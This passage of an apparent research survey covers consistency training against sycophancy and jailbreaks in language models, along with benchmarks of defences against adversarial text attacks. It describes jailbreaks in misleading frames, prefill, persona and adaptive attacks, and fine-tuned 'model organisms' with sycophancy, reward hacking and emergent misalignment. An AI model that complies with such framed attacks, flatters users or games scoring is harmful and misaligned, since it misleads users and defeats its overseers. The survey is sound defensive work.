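SCP is therefore adversarial training with a different way of searching for perturbations. Its loss contains neither a consistency term nor a Fisher penalty. The published algorithm has no step for choosing between the eigenvector's two opposite directions, so it may change some images in ways that increase the model's confidence in the correct class.

A second method in the paper, SPP (Single Point Perturbation), takes several gradient steps to maximise the sum of the cross-entropy and the KL divergence from the clean prediction. Like the first method, it trains with the labelled loss alone. The table compares both methods with training on examples from other attacks, for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns show percentage accuracy under attack.

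| Training | Median largest eigenvalue | AutoAttack | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0.301 | 64.93 | 48.74 |
| MI-FGSM, a gradient attack with momentum | 0.226 | 64.11 | 50.98 |
| PGD | 0.144 | 62.37 | 46.20 |
| PI-FGSM, an attack on patches of pixels | 0.133 | 64.22 | 48.37 |
| SPP | 0.113 | 70.15 | 60.33 |
| SCP | 0.029 | 70.47 | 55.25 |

SCP and SPP are clearly the most robust methods and have the lowest eigenvalues. Beyond that, the eigenvalue predicts little about robustness. SCP's median eigenvalue is a quarter of SPP's, but the two are almost equally robust under AutoAttack, and SPP is 5 points better under CW. TRADES has twice the median eigenvalue of PGD training, yet it is more robust under both attacks.

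SPP also did better than SCP on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs with 200 classes. Wei and colleagues suggest that the top eigenvector is harder to estimate with so many classes and that SCP relies too much on a single step. This problem should matter less for sentiment classifiers, which have only two or three classes.

The results on ViT-B/16 are more relevant to text, since BERT is also a transformer. All the methods in the comparison did worse on this network than on the convolutional ones. Its input gradients varied more from batch to batch, which Wei and colleagues believe makes the estimated worst direction unreliable. They also blame the lack of training data, because a transformer trained from scratch on a small image collection tends to underfit. BERT is pretrained on a large amount of text, so it may not have this problem.

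## Consistency training of large language models

Penalties on gradients, embedding shifts and Fisher information address small changes to a clean text. Chat assistants face larger changes, because a user can add whole sentences to a prompt. Most work on consistency training for these models concerns two problems, sycophancy and jailbreaks. Sycophancy is the tendency to adopt an opinion the user has stated, even if the model would have answered correctly without it. A jailbreak presents a harmful request in a misleading frame, such as a fictional setting, so that the model complies when it would otherwise refuse. In both cases, the clean text is the prompt without the addition, and the perturbed text is the prompt with it.

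A language model also has far more possible outputs than a classifier. A sentiment classifier assigns probabilities to two classes, while a language model assigns one to every possible answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{250}$ possible answers of 50 tokens. The pair losses for classifiers compare two predictions class by class. That is infeasible with so many answers, so consistency training for language models uses sampled answers or the model's internal activations.

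### Training on the model's own clean answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, took the first route.

 

Their method, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), matches outputs in three steps:

1. Give the model the clean prompt $x$ and record its answer $y$.
2. Add a biasing text, such as a user's opinion, to make the perturbed prompt $x'$.
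3. Fine-tune the model to produce $y$, token by token, in response to $x'$.

The loss is

$$-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x'), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the parameters before this training and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. The formula is that of ordinary fine-tuning, except that the model supplies its own targets. Averaged over many sampled answers, it equals the KL divergence from the clean prediction to the perturbed one, plus a constant. Output matching is therefore a consistency term that training estimates from samples.

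The targets come from the model before consistency training, so giving every prompt the same reply would not minimise the loss. The method therefore does not require the labelled loss that classifiers need, though the recipe adds an equal amount of general instruction data.

Chua and colleagues applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and tested nine forms of bias on seven question-answering tasks. Training against one bias reduced biased reasoning by 86% on tasks absent from training. The average reduction on forms of bias absent from training was 37%, less than half as large.

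### Matching activations inside the model

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which teaches a model to process a prompt and its perturbed version alike before it writes anything. ACT compares the prompts pair by pair, whereas SemRoDe aligned clean and attacked texts as groups.

A transformer keeps a running vector for every token, and each layer adds to it. These vectors form the residual stream. ACT records them for the clean prompt with the original parameters and trains the model to reproduce them on the perturbed prompt:

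$$\frac{1}{N|S|} \sum_{l=1}^{N} \sum_{t \in S} \big\| h_{\theta,t,l}(x') - h_{\theta_0,t,l}(x) \big\|_2^2$$

Here $h_{t,l}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$, $N$ is the number of layers, and $S$ is the longest run of tokens that ends both prompts. If a user writes "I think it's B" before a question, $S$ covers the whole question, but if the opinion comes last, $S$ may contain only the closing marker. Irpan and colleagues matched only the tokens in $S$ because matching at all positions made training unstable, and they note that this restriction weakens the method against text added at the end.

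Before training, they tested the idea by copying the clean activations into the model while it processed the perturbed prompt. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, then avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 86% of questions, compared with 49% without this copying. Copying the activations at only one layer gave 65%. Training with ACT reached 64%, less than half of the improvement that perfect matching at every position would bring.

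### Results on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues compared the two methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model. For sycophancy, they trained on multiple-choice questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and tested on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. For jailbreaks, they kept only requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but fulfilled when they were put in a misleading frame, which left 830 to 1,330 examples. The table shows the percentage of MMLU questions on which the model avoided the wrong suggestion and the percentage of framed harmful requests from the ClearHarm test set that it fulfilled.

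| Model | Avoided: untrained | Avoided: ACT | Avoided: BCT | Fulfilled: untrained | Fulfilled: ACT | Fulfilled: BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 54.4 | 16.9 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 71.3 | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 88.8 | 72.4 | 33.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 76.4 | 56.3 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 67.8 | 52.2 | 2.9 |

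The two methods performed about equally on sycophancy, although ACT's gain on Gemini was within the margin of error. BCT did far better than ACT on jailbreaks for every model. Neither method changed accuracy on unaltered MMLU questions by more than 2.5 points.

BCT protected Gemini but also made it answer fewer harmless requests that look harmful. It answered 75.5% of them, compared with about 94% before training and 88.3% with ACT. Part of this drop reflects how Irpan and colleagues chose the training settings, since some other settings reduced helpfulness less but improved safety less too. The test sets for harmless requests were small, with 86 and 105 prompts.

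The jailbreak tests used both frames from training and new ones, and the published results combine the two, so they don't show how much of the protection extends to new frames.

BCT and ACT change the model in different ways. On Gemma 3 4B, training with BCT increased the distance between the clean and perturbed activations, while training with ACT hardly reduced BCT's loss. A model can thus give similar answers without processing the inputs similarly, as Chen and Ji had already observed in classifiers. Training Gemini with both losses gave almost the same results as BCT alone, perhaps because ACT's weight was too small to have an effect.

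### Why the targets should be fresh

Developers often fine-tune a model on a fixed set of good answers. Irpan and colleagues describe two ways such a set can become outdated. If the developer changes the rules for what the model should answer, the old answers teach the old rules. If the answers come from a weaker model, the stronger one learns to imitate worse answers. Consistency training avoids both problems by generating its targets from the current model just before training.

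In their sycophancy experiments, Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before. When they trained it on fresh answers instead, accuracy was 89.1%.

For jailbreaks, the old answers came from the previous generation of Google models, and the evidence is mixed. When trained on these answers, Gemini answered 87.5% of the harmless requests in one test set, compared with 73.1% when trained on fresh targets, but it also fulfilled more harmful requests. Training on answers from a slightly older model may do little damage. Fresh targets still have the advantage that developers need not collect new answers when the rules change.

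### Learning from answers to the perturbed prompt

BCT generates its targets once, so the model never trains on the mistakes it makes in response to the perturbed prompt. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, reverse the arrangement:

1. The model answers the perturbed prompt with its current parameters.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the clean prompt and computes how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer.
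3. Training makes tokens less likely if the frozen copy finds them improbable.
4. The model writes new answers, and the process repeats.

For each token, the training signal is

$$\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x') - \log p_{\theta_0}(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x), \qquad y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x')$$

Summed over the answer and averaged over samples, this is the KL divergence from the perturbed prediction to the clean one. BCT uses the opposite direction. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request with probability 0.999 when asked plainly and 0.9 inside a misleading frame. If refusing and complying are the only two answers, the divergence is 0.10 in BCT's direction and 0.37 in the other. In BCT, one sample in a thousand would be a compliant answer, which the model would be trained to copy, whereas in on-policy training one in ten would be compliant, and training would make that answer less likely.

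Han and colleagues tested sycophancy on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using 14,222 training pairs and 6,000 test pairs. On average, the models chose the wrong answer the user suggested on 15.4% of questions before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after on-policy training. The test questions were new, but the suggestions had the same format as in training.

The jailbreak experiment used 100 harmful requests for training and 100 others for testing. Against a fixed set of jailbreaks, both methods reduced the success rate from 32–38% to at most 4%. Han and colleagues then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, which is a harder test because the attacks adapt to the defence. These attackers succeeded on about 97% of test requests against undefended models and on almost none after on-policy training.

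It is uncertain how much better on-policy training is than BCT, because the paper's figures conflict. The attacker's success rate against BCT averages 5% in the detailed results, but the abstract implies 13% and the introduction gives 87%. Based on the detailed results, on-policy training has only a small advantage.

BCT and on-policy training differ more clearly in their side effects. After BCT against sycophancy, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, lost 15 to 35 points on three tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. After on-policy training, it stayed within about 7 points of its original scores. BCT against jailbreaks reduced its accuracy to single digits on all three tests. On-policy training takes more computation because the model generates new answers at every step.

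Han and colleagues also used the method to train models to add relevant safety facts to their answers unprompted. The frozen copy received the relevant fact in its instructions, while the model in training received only the user's question. On topics absent from training, on-policy training did better than ordinary fine-tuning for two of three models and equally well for the third.

### Attention weights, MLP states and further threats

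The two main parts of each transformer layer are its attention heads, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, and its MLP (multilayer perceptron), which then processes every token separately. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) match these two parts instead of the residual stream.

Attention matching treats each head's weights for a token as a probability distribution over the earlier tokens and penalises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the clean and perturbed versions. MLP matching compares the vectors inside the MLP by the cosine of the angle between them:

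$$1 - \frac{\tilde h \cdot h}{\|\tilde h\|\,\|h\|}$$

where $h$ comes from the clean prompt and $\tilde h$ from the perturbed one. The penalty is zero when the vectors point the same way, whatever their lengths. Both methods average over all layers and over the tokens that the two prompts share. They train only the attention parts of the network, so MLP matching has to change what reaches the MLP.

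Averaged over five models, attention matching reduced biased reasoning on one sycophancy test to 2% of its original level and MLP matching reduced it to 19%. Both did better than BCT. The order changed on four other threats:

- In persona attacks, harmless-looking biographical facts in the prompt lead the model to adopt a harmful person's identity. BCT and MLP matching trained on one persona and prevented this for the 43 others as well, but MLP matching also made the model's ordinary answers worse.
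- In prefill attacks, the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's own answer. BCT removed the effect completely, while the internal methods had almost nothing to train on.
- Repeated rejection by a user can make Gemma models produce distressed-sounding replies. BCT nearly eliminated these, while all three internal methods made them more frequent.
- Some fine-tuned models misbehave only when a particular instruction is present. BCT reduced this to almost zero, including for paraphrases of the instruction that were absent from training.

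Token order probably explains the failure on prefill attacks. In these models a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so words placed after the prompt can't alter the prompt's activations. The clean and perturbed versions therefore already match, and the loss is close to zero.

Gautam and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 27B against one threat and tested it on the others. Lower numbers are better throughout the table. Sycophancy is relative to the untrained model, frustration is a score out of 10, and the prefill column shows the rise in compliance that the attack causes.

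| Training | Sycophancy | Harmful requests fulfilled | Frustration | Prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.49 | 4.50 | 0.52 |
| MLP matching on sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.47 | 5.91 | 0.34 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.40 |

Some protection carries over. Training on jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, although the training data contained no user opinions. But training against frustration raised the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

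Training on jailbreaks did not reduce the share of harmful requests fulfilled, although Irpan and colleagues reported a fall from 76.4% to 11.0% for the same model. The rates before training also differ, so the two tests probably used different prompts, but the discrepancy is a reason to be cautious about both sets of figures.

### New kinds of cue and new positions

These comparisons used different data and training settings. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four methods for training Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. The methods are BCT, ACT, attention matching and rate matching, which uses reinforcement learning to make the model choose the suggested option about as often with the suggestion as without it. Each method kept its own training settings, so small differences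 between their results may not mean much.

All four methods reduced the influence of wrong suggestions like those in training. On Gemma, BCT and rate matching removed at least three quarters of this influence, and the other two methods removed about half. The methods had less effect on five other kinds of cue, such as misleading worked examples. On Llama, BCT barely changed the influence of these other cues.

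Protection depended on where the suggestion appeared, even when the suggestion was familiar from training, which always placed it before the question. In one comparison on Llama, ACT removed 82% of the harmful influence when the suggestion came before the answer options and 17% when it came after them. Varying the position during BCT also protected both models against suggestions at the end of the prompt, but it halved Llama's protection at the original position.

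Gupta and colleagues also tested what happens when the user is right. They took questions that a model got wrong by itself and suggested either the correct answer or another wrong one. Training reduced the influence of both suggestions about equally. The model may have had little basis for telling them apart, since its own answer was wrong. However, using the correct labels to choose BCT's targets mostly weakened the protection without making it more selective. Gupta and colleagues point instead to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers whether the suggestion is right or wrong, which another team found to preserve the benefit of correct suggestions.

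A control experiment by Gupta and colleagues raises a question about what BCT adds. Training Gemma on its own clean answers, with no suggestions in the prompts, achieved two thirds of BCT's reduction in how often the model followed the familiar suggestion. The same training made Llama follow suggestions more often.

### When the clean answer is already wrong

Consistency training relies on the clean answer being worth copying. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested cases where it may not be. They deliberately fine-tuned 108 models, which they call "model organisms", to have particular faults, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. Two of these are ACT and BCT, and the other five generate new training answers by methods such as choosing the most confident of several samples.

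They produced sycophancy by training models on examples in which a user proposes the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model agrees. These models also agreed with wrong proposals. Other models exploited flaws in how a task is scored (reward hacking), behaved badly in general after training on a narrow set of harmful examples (emergent misalignment) or relied on misleading patterns in restaurant reviews. The table shows the change in how often each fault occurred, in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs per entry.

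| Fault | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Misleading patterns | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Sycophancy fell in only 2 of the 20 runs with ACT and 7 of the 20 with BCT. Chance could explain the BCT result but is unlikely to explain the ACT result.

Africa and Mani propose that consistency training strengthens behaviour that stays stable when the prompt changes and weakens behaviour that doesn't. Their sycophantic models praised the user in nearly the same words each time, while reward hacking took many forms. They attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to how the models behaved before consistency training. Ordinary models mostly answer clean prompts well, whereas the sycophantic models' answers to clean prompts often contained the fault already. This explanation is incomplete, since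 the paper's example of a clean prompt is a request for a greatest common divisor, with no opinion to agree with.

The finding is also narrower than the title suggests. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in base Llama models, which have had no training to follow instructions, but barely changed it (−0.2 points) in the instruction-tuned versions. Most assistants that people use are instruction-tuned, though a developer might apply consistency training before instruction tuning.

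Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for using consistency much more widely. Ordinary training judges each answer separately, but a sycophantic answer can look reasonable until one sees what the model tells a user with the opposite opinion. They therefore propose to train on the relation between answers, by maximising the average of

$$\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the model's answers to two related prompts. In the simplest case, $\phi$ is 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they are not. Consistent need not mean identical. If a model learns a new fact, its answers to questions that depend on the fact should change with it.

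One objection is that someone still has to define $\phi$ for every case. Pres and colleagues reply that checking whether two answers agree is easier than writing the right answer, and that language models can do much of the checking. They accept that a model could satisfy the objective by becoming evasive, and recommend combining consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness. They also cite Africa and Mani's finding that this training can amplify sycophancy.

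That finding exposes a gap in the objective, because $\phi$ penalises disagreement without specifying which answer should change. BCT and ACT always move the perturbed answer towards the clean one. Irpan and colleagues made this safe in their jailbreak experiments by keeping only requests that the model had refused when asked plainly. Where no such filter is available, Africa and Mani recommend removing stable faults such as sycophancy before consistency training and repeating the safety tests afterwards.

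## How far the protection carries over to other attacks

A defence usually works best against attacks that resemble its training. In language models, for example, bias-augmented consistency training worked less than half as well against biases absent from training. An attacker can also search differently among the same candidate words, take candidates from another source, change letters or whole sentences instead of single words, or adapt the attack to the defence. The remaining protection varies widely between these cases.

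### Another search among the same words

Changing the search method helps an attacker little if training has covered nearly all the permitted swaps. The attack still finds mostly swaps that the model has learned to ignore, whatever order it tries the words in. ATFL's CNN on AG News was equally accurate under FGPM and IGA, which use the same distance limit for their candidates, and BERT with FTML was equally accurate on Yahoo! Answers under all four attacks tested. SemRoDe, which learned from the output of a single attack, lost about 11 points when the attacker used a different search.

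### Candidate words that the defender does not know

Before 2021, each paper on defences set its own limits on the attacker, and several gave the defence the attacker's synonym list. Li and colleagues therefore compared eleven defences under the same limits, without giving any of them that list.

They set the limits by running five attacks on undefended BERT: TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-Attack, PWWS and the typo attack DeepWordBug. Accuracy hardly fell further beyond 50 candidates per word, so they made 50 the maximum. An attack could change up to 30% of the words in AG News and 10% in IMDB, or about 13 and 21 words respectively in texts of average length. The altered text also had to stay close in meaning to the original, as measured by a sentence encoder, and the attack could make at most 50 queries per word of text.

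Li and colleagues tested each defence against TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack on 1,000 texts per dataset. They left out genetic and particle swarm searches, which were slow and did badly under the query limit.

Defences that need synonyms took them from ordinary GloVe vectors, while the attackers used the counter-fitted version. The resulting synonym lists still overlap a good deal. The attackers' vocabulary contained 69.7% of the words in the defenders' lists, and for those words the attackers' lists included 73% of the defenders' synonyms. An attacker with an unrelated source of synonyms would be a harder test.

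The eleven defences fall into five groups:

- Data augmentation adds the output of an attack to the training set, and MixADA also blends clean and attacked examples.
- PGD-K, FreeLB and TA-VAT train on short embedding shifts, while FreeLB++ removes the limit on their length.
- InfoBERT, from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, adds two penalties based on information theory (explained below).
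- ASCC and DNE train on mixtures of synonyms.
- SAFER and RanMASK average the predictions on many random copies of a text. SAFER replaces words with synonyms, and RanMASK hides them.

The table shows percentage accuracy for BERT.

| Defence | AG News, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
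| Data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| PGD-K | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
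| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |

FreeLB++ did best in five of the six tests under attack, without losing clean accuracy. Data augmentation came second under TextFooler on AG News, but it had an advantage because training on an attack's output exposes the model to some of the attacker's synonyms despite the rule. With 1,000 texts per test, differences of two or three points could be due to chance.

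ASCC did far worse in the benchmark than in its own paper. Dong and colleagues reported that it raised BERT's accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack from 16.4% to 70.2%. In the benchmark, accuracy with ASCC was 19.4% under TextFooler and 11.0% under BERT-Attack. Dong and colleagues' attacker had about six possible replacements per word, all from the list used in training, whereas the benchmark's attackers had up to 50 from other sources.

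To measure the effect of the synonym list alone, Li and colleagues repeated the AG News test and gave three defences the attacker's synonyms.

| Defence | TextFooler, synonyms hidden | TextFooler, synonyms known | TextBugger, synonyms hidden | TextBugger, synonyms known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 46.6 | 41.2 | 55.4 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 44.9 | 28.2 | 42.2 |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 39.0 | 37.0 | 44.2 |

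Hiding the attacker's synonyms from these defences removed between 54% and 63% of their gain over undefended BERT, which scored 19.1% under TextFooler. Papers that use the same list for attacker and defender may therefore overstate the protection by a factor of two or more. But the list cannot be the only reason for ASCC's poor result, since ASCC reached only 39.0% even with the attacker's synonyms.

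Changing the source of the replacement words also altered the ranking of defences more than changing the search method did. In this benchmark, TextFooler and TextBugger both took synonyms from embedding neighbours, and the same three defences led on AG News under each attack. Under BERT-Attack, which takes its candidates from a masked language model, FreeLB++ dropped from first place to seventh on AG News and RanMASK led. RanMASK learns to classify texts with missing words, so it may depend less on which words the attacker substitutes.

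For candidates from a thesaurus, the main evidence comes from SemRoDe, which gained 16.6 points under PWWS after training on TextFooler's output.

### The 2025 benchmark

The 2021 benchmark covers one model and two datasets. Wang and Lin extended the comparison to newer defences, four models and six datasets. The SST-2 and MR datasets contain film reviews. MRPC tests whether a model can tell if two sentences mean the same thing, and SciTail tests whether it can tell if one sentence follows from another. SIQA and CSQA are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The models were BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, a newer embedding model with 567 million parameters. Wang and Lin left out generative language models because Llama 3 and Phi-3 were less accurate on clean text than these smaller classifiers.

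They accepted only defences that need no synonym list and no change to the model's structure. This rules out ASCC and FTML, and the benchmark contains no gradient or Fisher penalty either. It does include several methods that control the model's confidence. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class below one, and Wang and Lin tested a standard and an adversarial version. Training-time temperature scaling (TTSO) divides the logits by 10 during training. Their own variant, TTSO++, adjusts this temperature to the entropy $H(p)$ of each prediction:

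$$T = 10 + 0.5\, H(p)$$

The table shows BERT's percentage accuracy under TextFooler (TF) and TextBugger (TB).

| Defence | SST-2, TF | SST-2, TB | MR, TF | MR, TB | MRPC, TF | MRPC, TB | SciTail, TF | SciTail, TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 28.1 | 3.9 | 22.8 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 44.5 | 32.2 |
| PGD | 8.7 | 34.3 | 12.9 | 35.5 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 50.2 | 32.7 |
| FreeLB | 8.6 | 31.8 | 6.7 | 28.7 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 47.0 | 32.6 |
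| TA-VAT | 10.7 | 34.3 | 8.3 | 30.1 | 8.7 | 10.4 | 52.2 | 30.5 |
| Flooding-X | 11.6 | 30.4 | 5.4 | 27.0 | 7.5 | 7.9 | 49.6 | 35.3 |
| Label smoothing | 12.3 | 39.2 | 13.6 | 36.5 | 6.3 | 7.4 | 48.0 | 34.9 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.5 | 39.4 | 11.1 | 33.8 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 50.8 | 33.4 |
| TTSO | 41.6 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 41.6 | 39.7 | 52.0 | 48.2 |
| TTSO++ | 43.3 | 53.3 | 38.1 | 45.3 | 42.5 | 40.9 | 54.5 | 49.9 |

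Temperature scaling performs far better than the other defences on most of these tests and adds at most 10% to the training time, while PGD takes four to ten times as long as normal training. But the attacks ran with default settings, which do not correct for unusual confidence, and a later section explains why such results can be misleading. The advantage of TTSO++ over TTSO is also hard to explain, because with two classes the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature only varies between 10 and 10.35.

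The embedding-shift methods gained much less than in the 2021 benchmark, where FreeLB added 12.5 points under TextFooler on AG News. On SST-2 it added only two. One reason may be that TextFooler's default settings don't limit the share of words it changes. The shifts were also short, reaching about 0.2 at most (five steps of 0.03 from a starting length of 0.05), although the settings allowed a length of 1. Li and colleagues had found that longer shifts protect better. Wang and Lin also trained for only four epochs, while FAT needed about 30 to show its full effect. The results are therefore a fair test of the default settings, but they don't show how much these methods can achieve.

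In its own paper, Flooding-X doubled BERT's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News. Wang and Lin found small gains with BERT, but RoBERTa's accuracy under attack on SST-2 fell from 7.8% to 5.4%.

On the common-sense questions, TextFooler lowered undefended RoBERTa's accuracy from 71.2% to 58.0% on SIQA and from 59.9% to 48.2% on CSQA. The best defence added 5.0 points under attack on SIQA and 2.7 on CSQA, while TTSO added only about one on each. A large gain on film reviews therefore doesn't guarantee a large gain on other tasks.

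### InfoBERT and SMART on fixed test sets

InfoBERT limits how much information the model takes from each word. The mutual information $I(A;B)$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and it is zero when the two are independent. InfoBERT adds two terms of this kind to the cross-entropy loss and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} + \beta n \sum_{i} I(x_i; h_i) - \alpha \sum_{i \in A} I(h_i; z)$$

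where $n$ is the number of words, $h_i$ is the representation of word $x_i$ after the embedding layer, $z$ is the vector for the whole sentence, and $A$ is a selection of the words. The second term penalises the information that each representation carries about its word.

The third term ties the sentence vector to the words in $A$, the "anchor" words. To find them, InfoBERT ranks the words by the length of the loss gradient at their embeddings. It drops words with the longest gradients as easy to attack and words with short gradients as uninformative. Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the words between the 50th and 80th percentiles, which would be six words in a sentence of 20.

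The gap between performance on clean and attacked text has a proven upper limit that falls as the second term shrinks. However, the limit also includes a constant that training doesn't reduce, so shrinking that term doesn't guarantee a small gap.

The training data mattered much more than the method on Adversarial NLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool language models. The table shows RoBERTa-Large's accuracy in percent. SMART's figure comes from the SMART paper, so its training may have differed in other ways.

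| Training | Ordinary sentence pairs only | Adversarial pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 33.2 | 53.7 |
| FreeLB | 34.4 | 56.2 |
| SMART | – | 57.1 |
| InfoBERT | 36.2 | 57.3 |
| InfoBERT with FreeLB | 36.2 | 58.3 |

Adding adversarial pairs raised accuracy by about 20 points, while the methods themselves added 1 to 5 points. With ordinary pairs alone, every model stayed close to 33%, the accuracy expected from guessing among three answers.

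Wang and Wang's team also tested InfoBERT on fixed TextFooler examples, made from 1,000 SNLI sentence pairs to fool a normally trained model.

| Model and training | Examples made for BERT | Examples made for RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, normal | 0.0 | 44.9 |
| BERT, InfoBERT | 36.7 | 45.4 |
| RoBERTa, normal | 56.6 | 19.4 |
| RoBERTa, InfoBERT | 59.8 | 42.5 |

Most of the protection that InfoBERT appears to give against existing adversarial examples probably arises because retraining changes the model and the examples no longer fit it. RoBERTa's accuracy on examples made for RoBERTa rose from 19.4% to 42.5% with InfoBERT, but normally trained BERT scored 44.9% on the same examples because the attack had targeted another model. When each model was tested on examples made for the other, InfoBERT added only 0.5 points for BERT and 3.2 for RoBERTa.

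Li and colleagues ran their attacks directly against the defended models, which is a better test. Under TextFooler, InfoBERT did about as well as FreeLB on AG News but scored 10 points lower on IMDB.

The results on Adversarial SQuAD are more encouraging. Adding a sentence with a plausible wrong answer reduced the F1 score of a normally trained RoBERTa-Large from 93.5 to 72.9. InfoBERT raised this to 78.5 without using such sentences in training, and FreeLB raised it to 76.3. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with BERT-base, virtual adversarial training brought a similar gain of 6.6 points.

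### Typos and rephrased sentences

Neither benchmark tests rephrased sentences, and TextBugger mixes misspellings with word swaps. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (December 2025) uses separate attacks for different levels of text, such as characters and sentences. It argues that penalties on synonym embeddings fail against character-level and sentence-level attacks, and that output matching depends too much on the adversarial samples used in training.

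The main comparison tests BERT on PHEME, a set of tweets about news events. Journalists labelled each of the 6,425 tweets as a rumour or not. The DeepWordBug attack changes letters, while TFAdjusted, a variant of TextFooler, swaps words. TREPAT has a language model rephrase parts of the text, then applies the resulting edits in different combinations. ExplainDrive finds the words that contribute most to the prediction and changes them at several levels. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over 20 runs. Lower rates mean better protection.

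| Defence | DeepWordBug | TFAdjusted | TREPAT | ExplainDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9 | 58.3 | 43.6 | 75.0 |
| FTML (synonym embeddings) | 43.9 | 43.8 | 47.3 | 64.5 |
| Output matching | 44.5 | 42.0 | 37.6 | 56.5 |
| FIM (sensitivity penalty) | 56.5 | 59.1 | 52.3 | 72.9 |
| Adversarial training | 50.6 | 48.7 | 39.7 | 63.4 |
| FAT (embedding shifts) | 56.3 | 57.1 | 43.6 | 72.1 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 16.0 | 16.4 | 23.3 | 31.9 |

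These figures contradict the claim about characters. FTML, which trains without typos, lowered the typo attack's success rate by 13.0 points, nearly as much as the 14.4 points for word swaps. SemRoDe and SIWCon also help against typos without training on them.

The claim about sentences is better supported. FTML raised TREPAT's success rate by 3.7 points, and the spread between runs makes chance an unlikely explanation. FTML pulls synonyms together, which doesn't protect against changes in sentence structure, but it is unclear why it would make the attack more successful.

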